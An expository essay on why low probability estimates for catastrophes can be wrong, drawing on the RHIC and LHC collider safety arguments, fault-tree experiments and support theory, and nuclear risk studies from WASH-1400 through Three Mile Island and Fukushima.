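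Another view is that convection mattered more than radioactivity. Kelvin treated the Earth as a solid ball that loses heat by conduction. If mantle rock slowly flows, it carries heat up from the deep interior and keeps the outer layers warm for much longer. On this view, adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation would not have corrected it. The history therefore doesn't settle which omission caused the error, and an analyst who finds one missing hypothesis shouldn't assume that it was the important one.

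The two cases differ in how avoidable they were. A reviewer could have asked what the lithium-7 in the bomb would do, but nobody could have asked Kelvin about radioactivity, which was an unconceived alternative. The cases don't show how often such failures happen, because Ord and colleagues chose them as examples of failure. In the 1940s, Los Alamos had also investigated physicists' fear that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere alight. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers the laboratory's refutation fairly definitive, although the refutation left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than it had covered.

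### The strangelet estimate for RHIC

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. One fear was that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb nuclei, perhaps growing until it consumed the Earth.

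Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a natural version of the experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet created there might leave the collision at nearly the speed of light and break apart before it could stop, while one created at RHIC could be almost at rest. The physicists therefore considered rare, nearly head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in open space, which could leave a slow strangelet behind.

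Let $p$ be the chance that one RHIC collision creates a slow strangelet. "Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?" uses the density of cosmic rays to estimate that the gas that forms a star like the Sun would by now have collected about $10^{16}\,p$ strangelets. A star containing one would turn into strange matter and explode much like a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, and the paper argues that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets raised that rate by half, so $p$ must be below $10^{-19}$. At 20 billion collisions a year, the yearly risk from RHIC is then below 2 in a billion.

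Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. But most errors in a paper about strangelets wouldn't imply that strangelets will destroy the Earth. The added risk from errors would equal the original estimate if the chance of catastrophe given an error were about 1 in 1.5 million.

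In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for specific hypotheses that would defeat the argument by making the lack of extra supernovae irrelevant to RHIC. Strangelets might decay after anything from a millionth of a second to a million years, in which case they could survive long enough to do harm on Earth, but almost none would last until a star formed. They might turn into something harmless when they absorbed hydrogen, the main gas in space, but still grow when they absorbed heavier nuclei. Or the recoil from their own decays might speed them up until they broke apart in later collisions.

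Brookhaven's own panel relied partly on the survival of the Moon. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues accept in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that sufficiently unlikely assumptions about strangelets would defeat both the lunar and the supernova arguments. Kent reports that the panel's limits on the risk over ten years ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, a factor of 500,000, depending on the assumptions. At the weakest limit, the expected number of deaths would be 60,000. In an earlier draft, the panel had said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but it withdrew that description after criticism.

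The panel's main argument for safety was theoretical. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, their stable form would have to carry a negative charge, and a hot collision would have to create one. The panel considered each of these unlikely. It also pointed out that the assumptions under which the cosmic-ray arguments fail only remove one reason for confidence, and don't make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

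### A flaw in the argument from survival

Another fear was that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a more stable one. The new state would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues noted that about $10^{47}$ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have occurred in the region of space and time that could have affected us, compared with about $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions planned for RHIC. Since we are still here, they put the risk over the collider's lifetime below $2 \times 10^{-36}$.

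Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a flaw in this reasoning. Observers exist only in places that have escaped destruction, so they will always find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. Even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region like ours every 10,000 years, any observer would be in a region that had survived. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had already been running for five years on a flawed safety report when the paper appeared.

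Ord and colleagues mention this flaw just after the estimate of 2 in a billion, but it doesn't affect that estimate. Astronomers can observe stars exploding in other galaxies and survive to count them, but nobody can observe vacuum decay before it reaches them. The panel had listed the possibility that collisions trigger vacuum decay, so the flaw isn't strictly an omitted hypothesis. But the panel treated our survival as nearly impossible if collisions did trigger it. On Tegmark and Bostrom's view, that likelihood was wrong, because any observer would find that they had survived whether or not collisions trigger decay.

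Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a replacement argument based on the Earth's age. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before decay reached them. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if such disasters struck a given place more often than about once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, and put the yearly risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion ($10^{-12}$).

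Kent objected to the replacement in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argued that most disasters on their list can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a late-forming planet is as likely as an early one to survive long enough for observers to evolve, so the rate can't be inferred from when the Earth formed. He also noted that under cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 falls to 10, and that nobody had shown these assumptions to be improbable enough to ignore. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's date of formation only for vacuum decay. For the other disasters, they use the survival of other planets and old stars. They still assume the factor of 1,000.

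The original argument was therefore flawed, and so was an early version of the correction. These flaws are good evidence that $2 \times 10^{-36}$ was never a sensible degree of belief, though they don't mean that RHIC was dangerous. A reader would have needed to be almost perfectly certain of every assumption to accept that number.

### The layered argument for the LHC

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, had to address the possibility of creating black holes, which an earlier argument had excluded. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later sat on the Brookhaven panel, gave theoretical reasons why accelerators of the time couldn't produce them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions of the right kind, gravity could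 be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to create microscopic black holes.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built their argument in layers, each of which assumes that the previous ones have failed:

1. Such black holes should vanish almost instantly through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to evaporate. Physicists have derived this in several ways, though nobody has observed it.
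2. If they don't evaporate, most should keep the electric charge of the quarks that formed them. Cosmic rays would have created charged black holes too, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them. Both bodies are still here.
3. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, what matters is the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow dangerous inside the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have created black holes that destroyed dense stars called white dwarfs, which astronomers know to be over a billion years old.

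The two ranges in the third layer overlap, so together they cover every distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference. If $P(X \mid A)$ is that small, practically all of the risk comes from the second term of the formula.

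Ord and colleagues praise the layers of argument because the case fails only if every argument does. How much the layers help depends on whether the arguments fail for separate reasons. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But if a tenth of each argument's failures come from one shared mistake, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, and adding a third argument vulnerable to the same mistake hardly lowers it.

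The first two layers share some physics, because a black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process much like Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano use this connection to strengthen the case. Whatever prevented evaporation would probably also prevent the loss of charge, and charged black holes are the kind that the Earth and Sun would have stopped. The connection is less reassuring if physicists have misunderstood black holes more thoroughly. Giddings and Mangano concede that one process crosses the black hole's boundary while the other takes place outside it, so one might conceivably work without the other. The third layer is closer to independent, since it relies on ordinary matter, long-range gravity and the ages of stars.

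Mangano also co-wrote CERN's official review that year with four other physicists, so neither document was an independent check on the other. The review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), summarises the black-hole argument and then dismisses vacuum decay on the grounds that the Universe still exists. Tegmark and Bostrom had criticised this kind of reasoning three years earlier.

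Changing the experiment also means reworking the layers. Sokolov and Pshirkov's *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (2016) redoes the analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. It also adds ways for black holes to form in space that earlier studies had not considered.

Having different people assess a risk can also catch shared mistakes. Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. Kent's list of strangelet loopholes shows what one determined critic can find. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, though a model can pass this test and still be wrong about the largest ones.

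### Objections to the method

The formula needs a value for $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC we have very little idea what it is. In their example of a report that gives one in a billion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the answer depends almost entirely on this guess:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
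|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

"Probing the Improbable" argues that even rough estimates of the error term can show whether to take a risk report at face value. This term is the chance that the report's argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. For the LHC, the paper supposes that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the error term must then stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. The paper considers it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

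"Flawed" can mean two things here. If it means that the safety report contains some serious error, 1 in 10,000 may even be too low. But an error about white dwarfs would leave the Hawking radiation argument intact, so the chance of disaster given *some* error could be far below 0.15%. If "flawed" means that every layer of the safety argument has failed, disaster becomes much more plausible, but 1 in 10,000 is then probably too high. Ord and colleagues seem to use the first meaning to estimate the chance of a flaw and the second to estimate the chance of disaster given a flaw. Their general point still holds, because $10^{-40}$ is not credible under either meaning, but the LHC calculation doesn't show that the risk was unacceptable.

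A sensible starting point for $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is the probability one would have given $X$ if nobody had made the argument, which can be high or low. An engineer who learns that the safety analysis for a new reactor is worthless should worry, because reactors contain enough radioactive material to do serious harm. But someone who learns that the supernova argument about strangelets is worthless still has the panel's theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets don't exist.

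Critics also object that the method would forbid almost everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and if the stakes are high enough, even a tiny doubt seems to outweigh any benefit. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about AI risk by saying that the probabilities people claim for that risk are far from tiny.

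The pencil reply works well when someone has described a danger on one side only, as with strangelets. It is harder to apply to a danger nobody has thought of, because that danger has no known mechanism either. One can still say that an experiment is more likely to cause unforeseen harm if it creates conditions new to the Earth. By that standard, the cosmic-ray comparison matters even for unlisted dangers, because it shows that much of what a collider does is not new.

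The third objection is that the method applies to itself. Ord and colleagues might be wrong, and they agree. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one should simply accept the report's one in a billion, and a 10% chance that their revised figure of one in a million is right. The combined estimate is

$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7}$$

which is still a hundred times the report's figure. Serious doubt about the method therefore reduces the correction only tenfold. But the same arithmetic would let anyone with an alarming number dominate the average. A 10% weight on a claim that the risk is 1 in 10 would produce a total of 1 in 100, so everything depends on whether the claim deserves the 10%.

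### Which way the estimate moves

Rearranging the formula gives the change in the estimate once one allows for a flaw:

$$P(X) - P(X \mid A) = P(\neg A)\,\big[P(X \mid \neg A) - P(X \mid A)\big]$$

The estimate rises if a catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and falls if it is less likely. When the original estimate is extremely low, almost any value for $P(X \mid \neg A)$ will be higher. When the estimate is close to 100%, almost any value will be lower. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the estimate can end up anywhere in these ranges:

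| Estimate if the argument is sound | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.99 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| 30% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| 99.9999% | 99.0% | 99.9999% |

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed, for example because it omits a possibility. Allowing for this moves an estimate of 30% by less than one percentage point, and we can't say in which direction without knowing more about the flaw. An estimate of 1 in a million can rise about 10,000-fold, to roughly 1%, but can fall by only 1% of its value. For the same reason, a claim that a system is 99.9999% certain to work is probably too confident.

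A low estimate can also be too high. Analysts often build in pessimistic assumptions, as Dar and colleagues did when they supposed that only collisions between the heaviest nuclei create strangelets. Their 2 in a billion was an upper limit, not a best guess, so the risk could be much smaller, or zero, even if a step in the argument was wrong. An assessment can also omit something protective, such as a backup pump that would prevent most of the accidents on the list. If the engineer in the opening example had overlooked such a pump, finding it could lower her estimate by at most 1 in a million, whereas confirming the design fault would raise her estimate to 1 in 100.

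## Do lists of accident causes leave out too much?

Engineers who want the probability of an accident often start by drawing a fault tree. At the top is the failure they fear, such as a reactor losing its cooling. Below it are the events that could bring this about, then the causes of those events, and so on down to component failures and human errors whose probabilities they can estimate. Where any one of several causes is enough, an "OR gate" joins them. Where all of them have to happen together, an "AND gate" does. If the causes are independent, the engineer multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, causes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ give

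$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

which is close to their sum when they are all small.

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job, and both run on the same power supply. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the power supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of losing cooling is about 1.1 in 1,000. An engineer who forgets the power supply counts only the chance that both pumps fail, which is 1 in 10,000, so her estimate is 11 times too low. If she adds a third pump on the same supply, her estimate falls to 1 in a million, but the true risk falls only to about 1 in 1,000.

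In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he started a fire among electrical cables. The cables of supposedly independent safety systems ran close together. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that the fire damaged all five of the reactor's emergency core cooling systems.

### A car that won't start

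Two years earlier, the same three psychologists, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), had tested in *Fault Trees* whether people notice when a fault tree is missing large branches. They chose a familiar failure, a car that won't start. Their full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Each named branch listed specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals. College students considered 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start and estimated how many each branch would account for.

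Of these students, 93 saw the full tree. Another 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. A student who allowed for the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the one without starting, ignition and mischief.

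The table shows the average share given to "all other problems". The third column shows what that share would have been if people had forgotten the missing branches completely and scaled up the rest to total 100 delays.

| Group and missing branches | Full tree | If forgotten completely | Actual answer | If fully allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
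| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the share for "all other problems" nearly doubled when it should have grown sixfold, and even that increase came mostly from making the answers add up to 100. The students seem to have given the missing branches almost no weight. Much of the share that should have gone to "all other problems" went to the battery, which rose from 26% to 43%.

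Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. This is a little harsh, since the mechanics' answer was more than twice what it would have been if they had completely forgotten the omitted causes, though still less than half of what it should have been. With groups of 13 and 16, it is hard to tell how much their experience helped. The last column comes from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that they disagreed with the people who didn't see it, but not what stops cars from starting.

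A second experiment replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely to fail to start. Removing causes from the diagram therefore lowered their estimate of the overall probability of failure, as well as changing how they divided it among causes.

### Why people forget the missing branches

Later researchers found the effect in other settings. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo, for example, reported it in 1988 among hospitality managers. Its cause is less clear. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility.

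Availability is how easily something comes to mind. A student who reads about batteries and fuel has examples of those problems in front of him, but has to think of a broken starter motor himself. This fits with the mechanics doing better, because they have seen many broken starter motors.

Ambiguity means that a cause can belong to more than one branch. Edward Hirt and N. John Castellan argued in 1988 that people redefine the remaining branches to include causes from the missing ones. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a dead starter motor as a battery problem, since either way the engine doesn't turn. If so, he hasn't forgotten the starter motor, and his figure for "all other problems" is low partly because he has counted that cause elsewhere. But this alone doesn't explain why people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures less likely overall.

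The third explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree. People who draw such diagrams usually include the important causes, so a reader can reasonably infer that anything missing is minor. The instructions for the car study encouraged this inference by describing the branches shown as the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting. To distinguish between the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of.

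For a safety regulator, it matters which explanation is right. If engineers leave out causes because they don't think of them, more prompting and more experienced reviewers should help. If readers trust the diagram too much, making it longer and more professional-looking could make them trust it even more, whether or not it is complete.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory that covers these results. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, hold that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some amount of support $s(A)$, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that $A$ rather than $B$ is true is

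$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Suppose that $A$ covers exactly two possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, which can't both be true. In probability theory, the probability of $A$ is the sum of theirs. Support theory requires only that

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

so "unpacking" a category into its parts tends to raise its judged probability, even though the event is the same.

In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. The true share was about 92%, so in this case judging the causes separately brought the total closer to the truth.

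Pruning a fault tree packs several branches into "all other problems". If students divided the 100 delays in proportion to support, the remaining branches should all have grown by the same factor. In the tree without starting, ignition and mischief, the battery, fuel and engine branches grew by nearly the same factor (1.6, 1.6 and 1.5). But in the other pruned tree, ignition grew by a factor of 2.4 and mischief by only 1.4, as one would expect if some students counted battery trouble as an ignition problem. Availability and ambiguity may therefore both have affected the students' estimates.

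Unpacking the alternative to an event lowers the event's judged probability. A company can make an accident at its plant seem less likely by describing every safeguard separately, and a critic can make it seem more likely by describing every way the safeguards could fail. Tversky and Koehler found that the effects were weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. But participants in the car study estimated frequencies and the effect was still large, so asking for frequencies doesn't remove the problem.

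A short list makes people underestimate what it omits, but a long and vivid list can make them overestimate the total. Suppose a panel judges twenty frightening accident scenarios one at a time and is reluctant to give any of them less than 1%. Its estimates will add up to at least 20%, even if the panel would have given 5% when asked about accidents in general.

People tend to overestimate rare and dramatic dangers. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants estimated yearly US deaths from 41 causes after learning that car accidents killed 50,000 people. Their estimates for botulism, tornadoes and floods added up to nearly 1,500 deaths, while the actual total was about 300. They estimated under 1,500 deaths from diabetes, which killed about 39,000. Public discussion can also lead people to overestimate remote risks. In the 1970s, recombinant DNA researchers raised some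 remote risks of contamination, and soon regretted it as speculation about frightening scenarios spread.

Risk estimates depend on which causes a list names as well as how many. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming unusual examples of a category can lower its judged probability, apparently because they draw attention away from the common ones. An analyst therefore can't correct for a short list just by adding entries until the estimated total stops rising.

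Engineers have some protection from these effects because they calculate the probability at the top of a fault tree from failure rates instead of judging it. But as Slovic and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide which branches to draw. A reactor assessment typically has no branch for "all other problems", so anything the engineers leave out gets a share of zero, less than the students gave.

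### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

Nuclear power has the longest record of such calculations. In the early 1970s the US government wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was, but existing estimates varied widely. A history published by the American Nuclear Society quotes a worried official, Stephen Hanauer: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. It is also known as WASH-1400, or the Rasmussen report, after the engineer who directed it. Its central estimate was one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), with an uncertainty factor of 5 either way.

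The team combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the other direction. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Such diagrams for a real reactor contain perhaps billions of possible paths, so the team had to pick a small number it judged significant. It also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100.

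Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the NRC asked a group of seven, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed the method but not the numbers. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. For instance, the study treated shared causes of failure inadequately, but it also left out operators' ability to improvise, which had helped at Browns Ferry. They were sure only that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of 5.

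This is a common problem with expert judgement. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity, the truth should fall outside it 2% of the time, but in experiments it does so 20 to 50% of the time. Slovic and colleagues note that the reactor team had set its ranges by the same procedure that produces this overconfidence in the laboratory. Even the study's defenders agreed that its ranges were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the central estimate was probably 12 times too pessimistic, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

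No fault tree can include everything, so Lewis and colleagues asked whether the study had left out anything significant, meaning anything that would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Engineers could make such an omission because they did not think of an accident, or because they discarded too many small contributions without adding them up. The reviewers doubted the study's claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing to the risk.

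The group's members disagreed about how much else might be missing. In the three years since the study appeared, nobody had found a new type of accident that doubled or tripled the estimate, though some members had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others argued that if unlisted accidents were much more common than listed ones, several hundred reactor-years should have produced some near misses of unfamiliar kinds, and the group knew of none except possibly the Browns Ferry fire. These members concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more.

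The lack of any actual core melt was much weaker evidence. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, or 20 times the study's estimate, there would have been a 74% chance of no core melt in 300 reactor-years. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented. He doubted that anyone could analyse such a complex system well enough to be confident that known and unknown accidents together were much rarer than experience had already shown.

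### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Ten weeks later, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had stopped, and pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A misleading instrument reading suggested there was too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

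The Reactor Safety Study covered this kind of accident. It named small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human error as important contributors to the risk, and it considered relief valves that fail to close. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC paid these contributors too little attention in its research and regulation. But the study handled the operators' part poorly. It mostly counted failures to take necessary actions, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the situation and turned down a working safety system. The reactor also came from a different manufacturer than the two reactors the team had examined.

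The near-miss argument also turned out to have a gap. In September 1977, while the Lewis group was at work, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor of the same make as Three Mile Island. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The reactor was running at low power, somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious damage followed. The warning that some reviewers expected to see had already occurred, but it wasn't on their list. Experience can reveal a missing route only if somebody recognises that a minor incident could have become a serious accident.

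### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Backup diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high struck the site, which was prepared for about 6 metres. The water disabled most of the generators and the equipment that distributed their power, and three reactors melted down over the following days.

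Risk analysts had known for decades that a reactor can melt down if it loses all its power, and the Reactor Safety Study included such accidents. At Fukushima, they had underrated one cause of power loss, a tsunami. The plant's owner calculated in 2008 that a large offshore earthquake could send a wave of more than 15 metres to the site, but it treated the result as hypothetical and asked for further study. Japanese regulators didn't require a probabilistic assessment of tsunamis.

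The accident also showed that assessments had been too narrow. They usually covered one reactor at a time, so analysts could assume that neighbouring reactors would be in good order and might even supply power. At Fukushima, the flood hit several reactors at once, and explosions at some of them disrupted the work on others. Hydrogen from the third reactor travelled through shared ventilation pipes and blew up the building of the fourth, which had no fuel in its core at the time. A tree covering only the fourth reactor would not have included this explosion.

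In both accidents, somebody had described the main factors beforehand, so neither was an unconceived alternative in the strict sense. People went wrong in how they combined, weighted or acted on those factors. Two accidents are too few to generalise from, and accidents that nobody could have imagined may be rarer. But these two suggest that a regulator could gain a good deal by looking harder at combinations of known problems.

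### How US guidance treats completeness

An analyst who follows the NRC's guidance can handle a known omission by putting a pessimistic upper limit on its risk, adding the missing hazard to the assessment, or restricting the decision to what the assessment covers. For example, if the assessment leaves out accidents during shutdown, a plant might relax a maintenance rule only while the reactor is running.

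The American standard for these assessments lets analysts drop an external hazard, such as a nearby pipeline explosion, if they calculate under pessimistic assumptions that it contributes less than about 1 in a million a year. This is sensible for one hazard, but if the estimated total risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten dropped hazards, each just below the limit, could nearly double it. So the question Lewis and colleagues raised about small contributions still applies to every new assessment.

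Critics have also objected that analysts exclude some known causes of accidents by assumption. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained in 2000 that plant risk studies assumed that ageing did no damage, although aged materials had killed four workers. The studies also assumed that reactor pressure vessels could not fail, although a vessel that had become brittle had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to shut down. Because these omissions are known, an analyst could at least try to put an upper limit on the risk they leave out.

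The NRC guards against unknown omissions with protections that don't depend on the list. A plant that uses a risk assessment to justify changing its equipment or procedures must still keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection, however small the calculated increase in risk. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that can cool the fuel if the installed systems lose power. This equipment is useful whether a flood, a storm or an unlisted cause cuts the power. It won't help if the same event also destroys the portable equipment, or if the danger has nothing to do with cooling.

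### Predicted and observed core damage

The world's power reactors had accumulated roughly 21,000 reactor-years by 2026, about 5,000 of them in the United States. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of 1 in 20,000, one would expect about one core melt worldwide. The observed rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with major core melting, worldwide | 3 | 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
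| Reactors with major core melting, worldwide | 5 | 21,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Reactors, including four earlier or smaller partial melts | 9 | 21,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Major core melting in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where three reactors melted. The four partial melts in the third row happened at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, at a small experimental reactor in Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969, and at two gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent, France, in 1969 and 1980.

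People who think the predictions were roughly right would leave out the partial melts, because they involved early or unusual designs and damaged only a small part of the fuel. They would often leave out Chernobyl too, because its Soviet design differed greatly from the American reactors in the study. They also count Fukushima once, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Critics reply that a rate per reactor-year should count every melted reactor, and that excluding a design after it has failed makes any record look better. Both sides have a point, since the three Fukushima meltdowns aren't independent evidence, but an estimate of how many reactors will melt has to count all three.

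If accidents happened independently at the study's rate, there would be a 9% chance of three or more in 21,000 reactor-years and about a 0.5% chance of five or more. Whether the record looks like bad luck or a refutation therefore depends on whether we count accidents or reactors. The observed rates in the table are three to nine times the predicted rate. All but the highest are within the study's own factor of 5, which is better than its critics might have expected. But the agreement may be partly luck, because the study contained errors in both directions that could have cancelled out.

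The American figure on its own shows very little, because one event in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 reactor-years, on the usual 95% interval. The long-run average also may not apply to today's reactors, since operators changed their training and equipment after each major accident. Those changes would make the average too pessimistic, though ageing could make it too optimistic.

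Near misses supply more data. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a 1982 NRC report that screened 19,400 event reports from American plants between 1969 and 1979. The report identified 169 possible precursors to severe core damage and judged 52 of them significant, with Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. It estimated how close each event had come to an accident, and from this calculated a rate of severe core damage in those years of between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. An industry review estimated a much lower rate. The two sides disagreed about what the operators would have done next in each case, so estimates based on near misses still depend on judgement.

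The lowest predictions can't be tested against experience. Designers of some new reactors claim a core damage rate below 1 in a million a year. Supporting such a claim from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, would require about 3 million reactor-years without a core melt, which would take the world's present fleet around 7,000 years. When the predicted rate is this low, the chance that the analysis is unsound can easily be greater than the calculated risk.

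### Using the list without trusting the total

Many engineers defend these assessments by arguing that the total was never the most useful part. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) presents the method as a way for managers to find weaknesses in a design or its operation and decide which to fix first. Lewis and colleagues similarly advised the NRC to set its priorities by the relative importance of different accidents, and to avoid relying on absolute probabilities where data were poor.

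The Reactor Safety Study, for example, found that a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow in only one direction, contributed most to the risk of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor it examined. By 1978, the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it. The study also rightly emphasised small leaks and human error, and regulators might have been better prepared for Three Mile Island if they had acted on that advice sooner.

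Omissions affect rankings less than they affect totals, for the same reason that adding a third hypothesis doesn't change the odds between the two already listed. But a ranking can still mislead. If analysts use realistic figures for pumps and deliberately pessimistic ones for earthquakes, earthquakes may rank first only because of that choice. An omitted accident also has no rank, so a plant that allocates its whole safety budget by rank will spend nothing on it.

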